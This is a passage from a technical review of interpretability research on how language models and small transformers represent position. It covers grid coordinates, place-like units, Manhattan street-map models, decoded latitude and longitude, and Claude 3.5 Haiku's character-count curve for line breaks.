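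Requiring a unit to pass in all six formats puts one-square units at a greater disadvantage. If a weak coordinate unit had a 90 percent chance of passing in each format and a weak one-square unit had a 50 percent chance, the coordinate unit would have a 53 percent chance of passing in all six and the one-square unit less than 2 percent, assuming the formats are independent. In Martorell's data, some squares had no significant units at all in a given format, so no unit for those squares could have passed in all six. The model also rarely reached the goal in two of the formats and may not have represented the grid well there. For action correctness, Martorell relaxed the rule to five formats out of six, which raised the count from 286 to 1,560, but did not report a relaxed count for squares.

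### Rotated codes

The 4,096 units per layer are coordinates of the residual stream, where a place code could have any orientation. How much this affects Martorell's test depends on how much of the units' activity reflects position. Suppose position accounts for 10 percent of a unit's variance. If all of that 10 percent comes from x, the unit's correlation with x is √0.1, or 0.32, and the unit passes. If it comes from a randomly rotated place code, the unit's typical correlation with any one square is about 0.06.

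If position accounted for nearly all of the variance, the test would very likely have detected even a rotated place code. Each unit's map would be irregular, but with 25 squares, almost every unit would correlate at more than 0.32 with at least one of them, and with the same one in every format. The result therefore rules out a dominant, format-independent place code in any orientation, though the test could have missed a weaker one.

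### What the coordinate units may be following

The 448 x units need not have linear tuning, because many nonlinear tuning curves also correlate with x. A unit that only distinguishes columns 1 and 2 from columns 3 to 5 has a correlation of 0.87 with x. A unit that is active only in column 1, like a boundary cell for the west wall, has a correlation of −0.71.

Place units with wide fields could produce the whole pattern of results. Suppose δ in the place formula is two squares. A unit centred in the middle of the right-hand column then has a correlation of 0.84 with x but only 0.49 with its own square. A unit centred on the middle of the grid has a correlation of −0.91 with the border label and 0.48 with its own square. If three quarters of each unit's variance had other causes, all these correlations would halve. The first unit would then count as an x unit and the second as a border unit,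 and both would fail the test for single squares. Martorell's counts therefore can't rule out such units in LLaMA-3.1-8B, though this doesn't show that the model contains them.

Some x units may represent the model's next move rather than the agent's position. The activations were taken just as the model was about to write its move. When the agent is far to the right, the goal is usually to its left, so the agent's x coordinate is correlated with the horizontal move it needs. If the agent's and goal's squares are random, the correlation between x and the direction of that move is −0.63, more than twice the strength a unit needs to pass. A unit that favours LEFT over RIGHT could therefore look like an x unit in every format. This explanation fits the x units, which are in the intermediate and deeper layers, but not the y units, which are in the earliest layers. It is also weaker for the formats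 in which the model often chose the wrong move.

### Experiments that would decide

Neither of the two studies that cite Martorell most directly on this point repeats the search for units. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* leaves the analysis of activations to future work. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can see only the neighbouring squares in a 5×5 grid with obstacles. It finds that a linear readout recovers the map of explored squares very accurately, but it does not examine how single units are tuned.

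A simple first step would be to measure each unit's activation across the whole grid. The agent and goal can occupy different squares in 600 ways, and an experimenter could present all of them directly in every format, giving 24 observations per format for each agent position. The experimenter could then fit a ramp, a step, a bump of adjustable width and a border response to half of the data, and compare their predictions on the other half. To separate position from the upcoming move, the experimenter could examine the 100 arrangements in which the agent and goal share a column. The model never needs to move sideways in these arrangements, so a unit that still varies with x is not just encoding an upcoming LEFT or RIGHT.

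The same maps would settle the question about remapping. The analysis should let a unit prefer a different square in each format, but require that preference to stay the same when the wording changes slightly within a format. If many units had bumps that were stable within each format but moved between formats, the comparison with place cells would be stronger than Martorell's conclusion suggests. If the maps were mostly ramps, that would be real evidence for the coordinate account.

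A place code in the residual stream may be rotated, so a study should also count the dimensions that the 25 average activations span. Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on small grids. They analysed whole populations of units and found axes for x and y.

The type of probe also affects the result. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of a cell from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates. On 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear network was right for 75.7 percent of cells and a linear probe for 39.1 percent, and they conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But a linear probe with these inputs can separate any two types of cell only by a straight line across the grid, at the same angle for every maze. It would do badly on a maze whatever code the model used, so the gap in accuracy is not evidence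 for a place code.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes for coordinates to Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Martorell's model. The probes reached an R² between 0.35 and 0.39 at the best layers. But the model had to work out the position from a list of moves, and it answered at most 2 percent of these questions correctly, so the low R² values may reflect a failure to compute the position more than a way of encoding it.

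Showing which code the model acts on would require interventions. Luo and colleagues found that in 34 to 58 percent of the grid states they evaluated, depending on the model, a readout of the activations ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. Pushing the activations along the readout's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Adding changes to the activations learned from natural differences between prompts, such as whether a square was blocked or free, influenced the model's preferences more consistently.

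In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) use a design that could be adapted to the grid. They gave models short statements of relationships, such as who is whose daughter, and combined activations from different prompts. They took the difference between one person's activations in two family roles, then added it to a second person's activations and subtracted it from a third's. The models then answered as if the second and third people had swapped roles. Another experiment tested whether models use a chain of relationships to give each person a location in an internal coordinate system. The models mostly stored separate links between pairs of people and combined them when a question required it.

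On the grid, the equivalent test would add the step from column 2 to column 3 to prompts with the agent on other squares and, above all, to prompts in other formats. The experimenter should place the goal where a shift to the right changes the correct move. For example, if the goal is in the agent's own column, the model should answer LEFT after the shift. If the step worked on every square within one format but not in the others, the model would be using coordinates that depend on the wording, which a search for units common to all six formats would miss.

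## Coordinates and maps decoded from trained transformers

Martorell's prompts included the agent's location. Language models also learn about real places during training, and they may represent where the Caspian Sea is even when the prompt contains only its name.

### Latitude and longitude from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to these recordings to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest model (70 billion parameters), the probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places not used to fit them. They reached 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

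Nonlinear probes scored 0.93, 0.87 and 0.31 on the same three sets. Gurnee and Tegmark took the small differences from the linear probes' scores as strong evidence that the models represent space linearly, or at least that space is linearly decodable. Only the second claim follows, because a linear probe can also read coordinates from a place code.

They describe such a case themselves, in which the model has a separate feature for each country. A probe could predict latitude by summing these features, each weighted by its country's latitude. This would put every place at the centre of its country, which would be accurate enough for a high R², even though the model would represent only which country a place is in. These features would be a coarse place code, with each one active in a single region of the map.

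"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tested whether the probe was only combining separate country features. It left out all the places in one country when fitting the probe, so the probe could not learn that country's weight. The error for each place was the fraction of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, which would be 0.5 by chance. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. The activations therefore hold more than unrelated country features, but features for larger regions, such as continents, could produce the same result.

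Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest points. Such a mesh would be closer to overlapping place fields than to an axis code.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also searches for single MLP neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a coordinate probe. The "space neurons" it finds are sensitive to the location of both cities and natural landmarks. But because the search selected neurons for their resemblance to the probe, it would have missed a neuron that responds to only one region.

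Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the model may not use the information their probes read, but they regard the space neurons as strong evidence that it does, because these neurons acquired their weights without any training on coordinates. Critics still dismissed findings of this kind as mere correlation. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, responded by intervening on spatial representations in two other language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The interventions affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that depends on geographic information. Spatial information therefore influences these models' behaviour, but this is compatible with either a place code or an axis code.

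### Coordinates in a 4×4 grid

Researchers have more control when they train a model only on movement. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on 4×4 grids whose squares have random two-letter names. A training sequence alternates names and moves, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise where "cd" is and has to work it out from the moves.

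One GPT-2 model learned to predict the next move and square in random walks of 120 steps. Linear probes for x and y reached an R² of 0.15 at the first of its 12 layers and about 0.93 at layer 8. The probes' directions for x and y were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Baumgartner and colleagues see this as a sign that the model represents x and y independently. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in the model's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

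The geometry of the whole population provides better evidence. By layer 7, the squares' average activations vary most along two directions, which line up with x and y. If sixteen units each responded to a single square, the averages would vary equally in 15 dimensions, so no two directions would stand out. Place units with very wide fields could still produce this geometry, because together they are almost an axis code.

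In layers 11 and 12, the model groups the squares by the moves available from them. The four central squares, which allow every move, form one cluster. Squares on the same side of the grid cluster together, and each corner has its own cluster. A unit that responds when only SOUTH and EAST are possible would be active only at the north-west corner, so it could be mistaken for a place cell even though it would represent the available moves and not the location.

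### Removing the moves

Baumgartner and colleagues also tested at which layer the model no longer depends on the list of moves. At the input to a chosen layer, they set the activations at every move token except the last to zero and left the names of the squares intact. The model then had to complete a loop, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the correct answer is "aa". If the tokens for the squares already hold the information the model needs from the moves, zeroing the moves should make no difference.

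Removing the moves at early layers gave close to zero accuracy on loops of 4 to 12 steps, but removing them at layer 8 or later gave 100 percent. The model could handle two-step loops, which only go back and forth, when the moves were removed at layer 2 or later. Several attention heads in the first layer attend to the previous square, which is all the model needs to reverse its last move.

The probes show that coordinates are available by layer 8, and the ablation shows that the model no longer needs the moves by that layer. Neither result establishes that the model uses the coordinates to complete the loop, because the experimenters never changed them. The model could instead be using a place-like representation at the square tokens, which would also survive the removal of the moves. A more direct test would shift one square's x coordinate in the activations and check whether the model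 completes the loop at a different square.

### The street map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger case, transformers trained on routes through a Manhattan street network of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence lists a start and a destination, followed by compass moves such as N or SW. The model trained on random walks almost always chose a legal move, and a linear probe identified its current intersection 99 percent of the time.

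Vafa and colleagues argued that these tests are too easy. They proposed that if two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of a possible 1 on this test. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

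In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk model's activations recorded at each of 4,516 intersections, then subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. At layer 18, they could identify the taxi's location by finding the average closest to the current activation. This worked at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested.

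They then edited the model's representation of the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move west of its goal, and another intersection, T, is one move south of the goal. They subtracted the direction for X and added the direction for T. If the model then treats the taxi as being at T, it should choose N instead of E. In 200 such scenes, the model chose the right move for the new position 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they used random intersections.

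The model also represents the streets between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 77 percent of about 8,900 streets.

They trace the bad routes to a weak position signal. The routes behind the reconstructed map were unusually long, with a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. When the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal, the signal for the true intersection weakened sharply, and the directions representing other intersections interfered with it. The model then sometimes chose a move that would be legal at a different intersection. These conditions held in 5 percent of the states on such rides but accounted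 for 57 percent of the rides that left the street network.

The continuation test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. The activations at the end of both routes identified that intersection correctly in every pair, but 94 of the pairs still failed the test. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the test score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but the score is still well below 1, so the edit fixed only part of the problem.

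The two studies partly disagree about what recovering a map means. Vafa and colleagues define it by the model's output, and by that standard the model has still not recovered the map. But the strange streets in the reconstruction are not good evidence that the model's internal map is equally strange.

### Separate places or coordinates?

Beckmann and colleagues found one direction per intersection, but their method would find one under any code, so the result does not in itself favour a place code. If a network had only an x unit and a y unit, averaging their activity at each square of the 5×5 grid would still give 25 different vectors, all in one plane.

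It takes 244 dimensions to capture 90 percent of the variance among the intersection directions, far more than two coordinates could span. But the 4,516 directions can't all be at right angles to one another, because the space has only 1,600 dimensions. On average, a direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

How much two intersections' directions overlap depends mainly on which moves are legal at each. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves, and 91 percent of the directions were closest to the average of their own group. Distance on the map mattered less. Among pairs with the same legal moves, the average cosine was 0.29 for the closest fifth and 0.21 for the farthest fifth.

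The tuning curve of such a direction would therefore peak at one intersection, with weaker responses at other intersections that have the same legal moves, many of them far away. Having one preferred location makes the direction place-like, but its response would not fade smoothly with distance from that location the way a typical place cell's does.

A linear readout of the intersection directions at layer 6 also predicted the latitude and longitude of new intersections, with an R² of 0.99. An untrained network with the same architecture reached about 0.5, perhaps because the average activations at an intersection reflect which starts and destinations are common nearby. The readout was tested on a fifth of the map's intersections and could be fitted on the rest. Leaving out a whole district would have been a harder test, like leaving out a country in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment.

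The Manhattan model contains both coordinates and information specific to each intersection, but Beckmann and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it uses latitude and longitude. Their position edit can't show this, because swapping one intersection's direction for another's changes both kinds of information at once. There is better evidence that the model uses the intersection-specific information. Legal moves vary irregularly from one intersection to the next, so a weighted sum of two coordinates could not produce them. Yet when Beckmann and colleagues passed an intersection's average activations directly to the model's output stage, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 percent of intersections.

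### A compass that points to the goal

Reaching a destination requires more than knowing the legal moves, and Beckmann and colleagues found that the model also represents the direction from the taxi to its goal. They call this representation a "goal compass". It lies in a plane in activation space, where the angle corresponds to the bearing of the goal. At layer 16, they could decode the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees.

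Setting the compass to a chosen bearing and letting the model make 12 moves sent the taxi in roughly that direction, again with a median error of 18 degrees. With the compass removed, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but the model reached distant goals in 23 percent of rides, down from 94 percent. Removing a random plane instead made no difference.

The two axes of the compass follow the cosine and sine of the bearing, so the code resembles axis coding for a direction of travel. It does not encode where the taxi is, since two taxis in different parts of Manhattan have the same compass reading if their goals lie in the same direction. To compute the bearing, the model must compare the taxi's location with the goal's. Latitude and longitude would be convenient for this, but it is not known whether the compass depends on them.

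### How the training routes affect the code

The same architecture can learn very different representations when it is trained on different routes. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measures to all three of Vafa and colleagues' models. One was trained on shortest paths and another on "noisy" shortest paths, which are the shortest after the street lengths are randomly changed. In the detour test, the experimenters replaced the model's choice three quarters of the time with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

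| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection recovered by a probe | Median error when steering the compass | Rides that succeeded despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

The models trained on shortest paths encode direction well enough to use it, but they encode the street layout poorly. This is probably because the bearing of the goal already predicts most moves on a shortest path. On a random walk, the next move could be along almost any street, so the model predicts best if it encodes exactly which streets leave the current intersection.

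Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar difference on their grids. They trained a second model to give the shortest path between two squares after seeing a walk that visited every square once. It was always right on such walks, but on a 5×5 grid it solved only 3.6 percent of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. It represented squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid almost identically, so its activations did not form a clean map.

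Further training on partial random walks made this model more flexible and its activations more grid-like. But when the experimenters removed the earlier moves, the performance of both shortest-path models recovered only gradually across the layers, without the jump at layer 8. Both models seem to keep relying on the moves without ever combining them into a stable map.

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of route type. Vafa and colleagues trained their random-walk model on 91 million sequences, their noisy-shortest-path model on 31 million, and their shortest-path model on 2.9 million. Baumgartner and colleagues' models also had different tasks, since the shortest-path models were trained only to produce the answer, not to predict the walk before it. Model size is a less likely explanation, because Beckmann and colleagues examined a much narrower model, also trained on random walks,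 that identified intersections just as well as the large one did.

### A blurred grid in a language model

General-purpose language models are not trained on just one map. Arghal and colleagues used the nonlinear probe described earlier to reconstruct the whole grid in the prompt from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. The probe was right for about three quarters of the cells on 11×11 grids.

The reconstructed maps are blurred. The nonlinear probe usually labelled the agent's true cell correctly, but also gave that label to several surrounding cells. The cell it rated most probable was on average less than two steps from the agent's real position, even on a 15×15 grid. The probe decoded walls less accurately.

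This blur looks like a broad place field, but it could have other causes. A probe reading slightly noisy coordinates would also spread the agent's position over neighbouring cells. Arghal and colleagues also repeated the rarer labels in the training data until all labels were equally common. Only one cell in each grid contains the agent, so this encourages the probe to label too many cells as the agent.

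On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that some mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. However, the moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall, so the reconstruction does not fully capture what the model uses to choose moves.

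The map also changes as the model works. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 percent, while another probe became better at predicting the next move. The results of position-coding tests in such a model therefore depend on when the experimenter records the activations.

### Links instead of locations

Without a place code or coordinates, a network could still answer questions about a layout by storing only how pairs of things are related, such as "B2 is east of A2", and combining these links when needed. On the 5×5 grid, 40 links would connect all neighbouring squares. To find the direction from one corner to the opposite one, the network would have to follow eight links, whereas with coordinates it could subtract one position from the other.

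Qin and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish links from a coordinate system. They gave a language model two prompts that differ only in the first relationship:

- "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."
- "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."

In the first prompt Carol is Alice's granddaughter, and in the second she is Alice's sister. The experimenters kept the first prompt's activations up to and including the second "Beth", and took those for the final "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt. They then asked how Alice and Carol are related.

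If the model gives each person a location as it reads, Carol's activations should encode her location from the second prompt, and the model should treat her as Alice's sister. If the activations encode only the link between Beth and Carol, the model should combine that link with the one between Alice and Beth in the first prompt, and treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

Qin and colleagues tested 11 models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of problem covering family trees, orderings such as who is older, interactions that promote or suppress something, and equivalence. For most kinds of problem, the answers generally matched the stored links. This included orderings, which could be answered from positions along a single axis. The exceptions were mostly in family trees, where some answers shifted towards those expected from a coordinate system. The models may therefore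 combine some relationships in advance.

None of these tasks involves navigation, and each prompt relates only three people or things, so a coordinate system would be of little use to the model. Baumgartner and colleagues' loops are more demanding. In the loop from "aa" through "bb", "cc" and "dd", the prompt never shows a move between "dd" and "aa", so their model has no stored link to follow and must combine the directions of all the moves to find that they lead back to the start. That model was trained on a million grids with the same geometry, which may be why it developed coordinates while general-purpose models rely on links. Repeating Qin and colleagues' experiment with statements such as "the school is east of the bank" would help show whether the difference comes from the training or from the kind of relationship.

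## Place-like features for position in a line of text

Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break before they pass a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a language model has to track how far along the line it is. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each respond to one stretch of the line, and they compare these features to place cells.

Suppose a text has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". The line already has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits.

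A person can see whether the next word fits on a line, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has, and the prompt doesn't state the line width. The model therefore has to estimate the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written. To test whether Haiku could do this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose passages and rewrapped them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width.

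### Ten features along the line

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features. They computed each feature's tuning curve, which is its average activation at each character count, and found ten features in the early layers with smooth curves that depended strongly on the count. Each of these features is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap enough that two features are active for most counts. In the aluminum example, two features active on the word "called" respond to roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The ranges are wider for features that respond further along the line.

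Gurnee and colleagues liken these features to place cells on a straight track, because both divide a continuous quantity among elements that each respond to part of its range. They compare the widening to how brains represent numbers, with broader tuning for larger quantities. They note that the analogies are imperfect. One difference is that a place cell is a single neuron, while each of these features is a direction in activation space.

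A feature that is active 20 to 45 characters after the last line break could resemble either a place cell or a boundary cell. Changing the line width helps distinguish the two, because place fields can stretch when an animal's enclosure is resized.

Gurnee and colleagues describe three features for the range from 20 to 45 characters. One responds in this range at every line width, so its range depends on the distance from the start of the line, which makes it more like a boundary cell. Another responds mainly when the lines are long, and the third mainly when the end of the line is near. These two resemble place cells that change their firing rate when the surroundings change.

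Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which also widened in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the way the features divide the line is not arbitrary, although a bias shared by all sparse dictionaries could also explain the agreement.

### A curve in six dimensions

The linear probe's accuracy in predicting character count (R² of 0.985) is compatible with these overlapping features. But the average activations for different counts lie on a twisting curve, which is evidence against a simple axis code. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variance in these averages.

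When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Between those points, the relative strengths of two or three neighbouring features indicate the position, so ten features can represent 150 counts.

The curve also ripples. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts still further apart are similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and attribute it to packing many positions into few dimensions.

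They illustrate it with positions around a circle, each with a vector that should resemble only those of its close neighbours. This is easy with 150 dimensions. With only five, the best approximation uses a constant, a sine and cosine that go through one cycle around the circle, and another pair that goes through two. If all five have equal weight, the similarity between two positions separated by an angle φ is

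$$s(\varphi) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\varphi + 2\cos 2\varphi}{5}$$

This value is 1 for identical positions, −0.2 for positions a quarter of the circle apart, and 0.2 for positions on opposite sides. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six closest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

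Sines and cosines also describe Haiku's real curve well. They explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions. Activity in such a dimension rises and falls repeatedly over the line of text, as a grid cell's firing rate does along a track.

### Why neither one dimension nor 150

With a single dimension, Haiku could get finer resolution only by using longer vectors. The vectors for 41 and 42 characters must be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, and 150 steps of that size would make the last vector far longer than the first. Transformers also rescale their activation vectors before using them, so a vector's direction matters more than its length. Points on a straight line cover at most 180 degrees of direction, which leaves about 1.2 degrees per character. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep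 neighbouring counts well apart while all the vectors stay about equally long.

Representing the count in a single dimension would also make it hard to compare with the line width. A linear operation can only stretch or shift a single number, but it can rotate a curve in several dimensions. Haiku's attention heads use such rotations to make the comparison.

At the other extreme, Haiku could give each count its own dimension, like the one-square units on the grid. This would take 150 dimensions, whereas six hold most of the variance. It would also handle errors badly, because the vector for 42 characters would be no closer to the one for 43 than to the one for 140. Haiku's early estimates are noisy. After layer 1, probes that choose among the 150 counts are typically off by about five characters.

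Networks may learn curves for reasons besides efficiency. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* proves that regularities in text can produce such shapes in models that represent words as vectors. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and this symmetry arranges the months in a circle. A character count is not itself a word in the text, so the proof does not apply directly to position in a line.

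### Building the count from token lengths

Haiku's initial vector for each token contains information about the token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count. One head attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so strong attention to the line break indicates a low count and no attention to it indicates a higher one. The head then adjusts this rough estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads stop attending to the line break at different points.

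In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line in activation space, and only the sum of several heads forms a curve. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the representation of the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

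### Comparing the count with the line width

At the line-break tokens, Haiku represents the width of earlier lines with another set of overlapping features and another curve. It has to compare this width with the count at the current token to calculate how much room is left.

A weighted sum of two place codes can't detect when their positions match, but an attention head can, because it multiplies vectors. The head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Suppose, to simplify, that the count and the width both lie on a circle, with each character corresponding to a turn by the angle ω. If the head rotates the count forward by a further ε characters, the dot product for count *i* and width *w* is

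$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\omega\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The head's attention to the line break is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. With ε = 8, it peaks at character 42 of a 50-character line and at character 92 of a 100-character line. If the character count *i* and the line width *w* were each represented by a single number, their dot product would be proportional to *i* × *w*. It would keep growing as the line filled up, without marking when the limit was near.

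Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and call them boundary heads. They trained one set of probes for the count and another for the width, then compared the probes' directions. They report that in the residual stream the cosine between the two sets is at most about 0.25, and is highest when the count equals the width. After a boundary head transforms the vectors, the cosine reaches nearly 1, and is highest when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

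One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain in a line, because its response peaks at one distance from the end and falls off on both sides. One head, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues describe in detail, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces a curve that lies almost entirely in two dimensions, with the different distances evenly spaced along it.

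The output of these heads activates features that each respond at certain distances from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to boundary cells. Haiku has to infer the boundary from the lengths of earlier lines, because it is not visible in the text.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90 percent of the way through its layers, Haiku compares the remaining space on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for different numbers of remaining characters and different lengths of the next token. The two quantities vary along directions almost at right angles, and their curves bend only moderately. The representation is therefore closer to a pair of coordinates than it was in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that fewer dimensions are enough because the range of values is much smaller.

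If *r* characters remain on the line and the next word takes up ℓ, including the space before it, the word fits when *r* − ℓ is at least 0. In the example, eight characters remain, so the difference is −1 for "aluminum", which takes up nine, and 4 for "tin", which takes up four. A flat boundary in activation space can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. It ranked a random position that needed a line break above a random position that didn't about 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly. Either coordinates or place-like features would allow such a boundary.

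The model's late layers contain features that depend on both quantities. Some are active only when the likely next word is too long to fit, and they make a line break more probable. Others are active when the word just fits, and they make a break less probable. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku handles words of several tokens.

### Testing the mechanism

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main dimensions of the character-count averages at one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

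They also changed the count in the aluminum example. They subtracted the average activation for the original 42 characters and added the average for another count *c*:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The researchers made this substitution in three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the count for "also" six characters below the count for "called". Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution for the number of characters remaining also worked. The experiments show that Haiku uses this part of activation space, but they can't show whether it uses ten separate features or a continuous curve, because the average for each count contains both.

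Another experiment changed the text itself. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@" in git diffs, files that list changes to code, where "@@" can mark a place to restart the count. Gurnee and colleagues therefore predicted that inserting "@@" into the aluminum example would disturb the count, even if the line length stayed the same. The heads did attend to the inserted characters, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly.

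They then tried 180 different two-character insertions. A line break had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion and remained the most likely prediction after most insertions. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, such as ">>" and "||". Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the prediction more. "@@" also misled Haiku when it had to say which of two lines was shorter. Gurnee and colleagues compare these errors to visual illusions, in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks, but do not claim that the underlying processes are the same.

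The curve and the behaviour also develop together during training. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The curve for character count emerged abruptly, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the dimensions that represent the count had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve formed.

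### Features and curve as two descriptions

The ten features and the curve describe the same activity. The features represent the count as ten activations, most of them zero, while the curve represents it as a location that moves along the curve as the count changes. Either description can be recovered from the other, apart from small reconstruction errors.

The computation is simpler to describe with the curve than with separate features. A description of a boundary head in terms of features has to list how strongly each pair of count and width features increases the head's attention. With ten features of each kind, the list has 100 entries. On the curve, the same operation is one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax" on explanations that use only separate features.

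The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. They first tried using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned from the features which quantities to measure. Fitting a curve requires a quantity they can name and measure, so they used only features for steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum".

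Each coordinate of the residual stream is only a projection of the curve onto one axis, so its activation would typically rise and fall repeatedly along the line instead of peaking in one place.

### The same curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't examine its activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted line breaks correctly 12 to 20 percent of the time, and Google's Gemma-2 models 71 to 78 percent. Pythia-410m, a small research model, was right 64 percent of the time, far more often than the much larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suspects that training data matter more than size.

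Linear probes for character count reached an R² of 0.79 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. These scores do not closely track how well the models predict line breaks. The probe reached only 0.49 in one Gemma-3 model, although models in that family predicted 64 to 75 percent of the breaks. It reached 0.74 in Pythia-160m, which predicted only 36 percent. A model could count accurately using a curved representation that a linear probe fits poorly.

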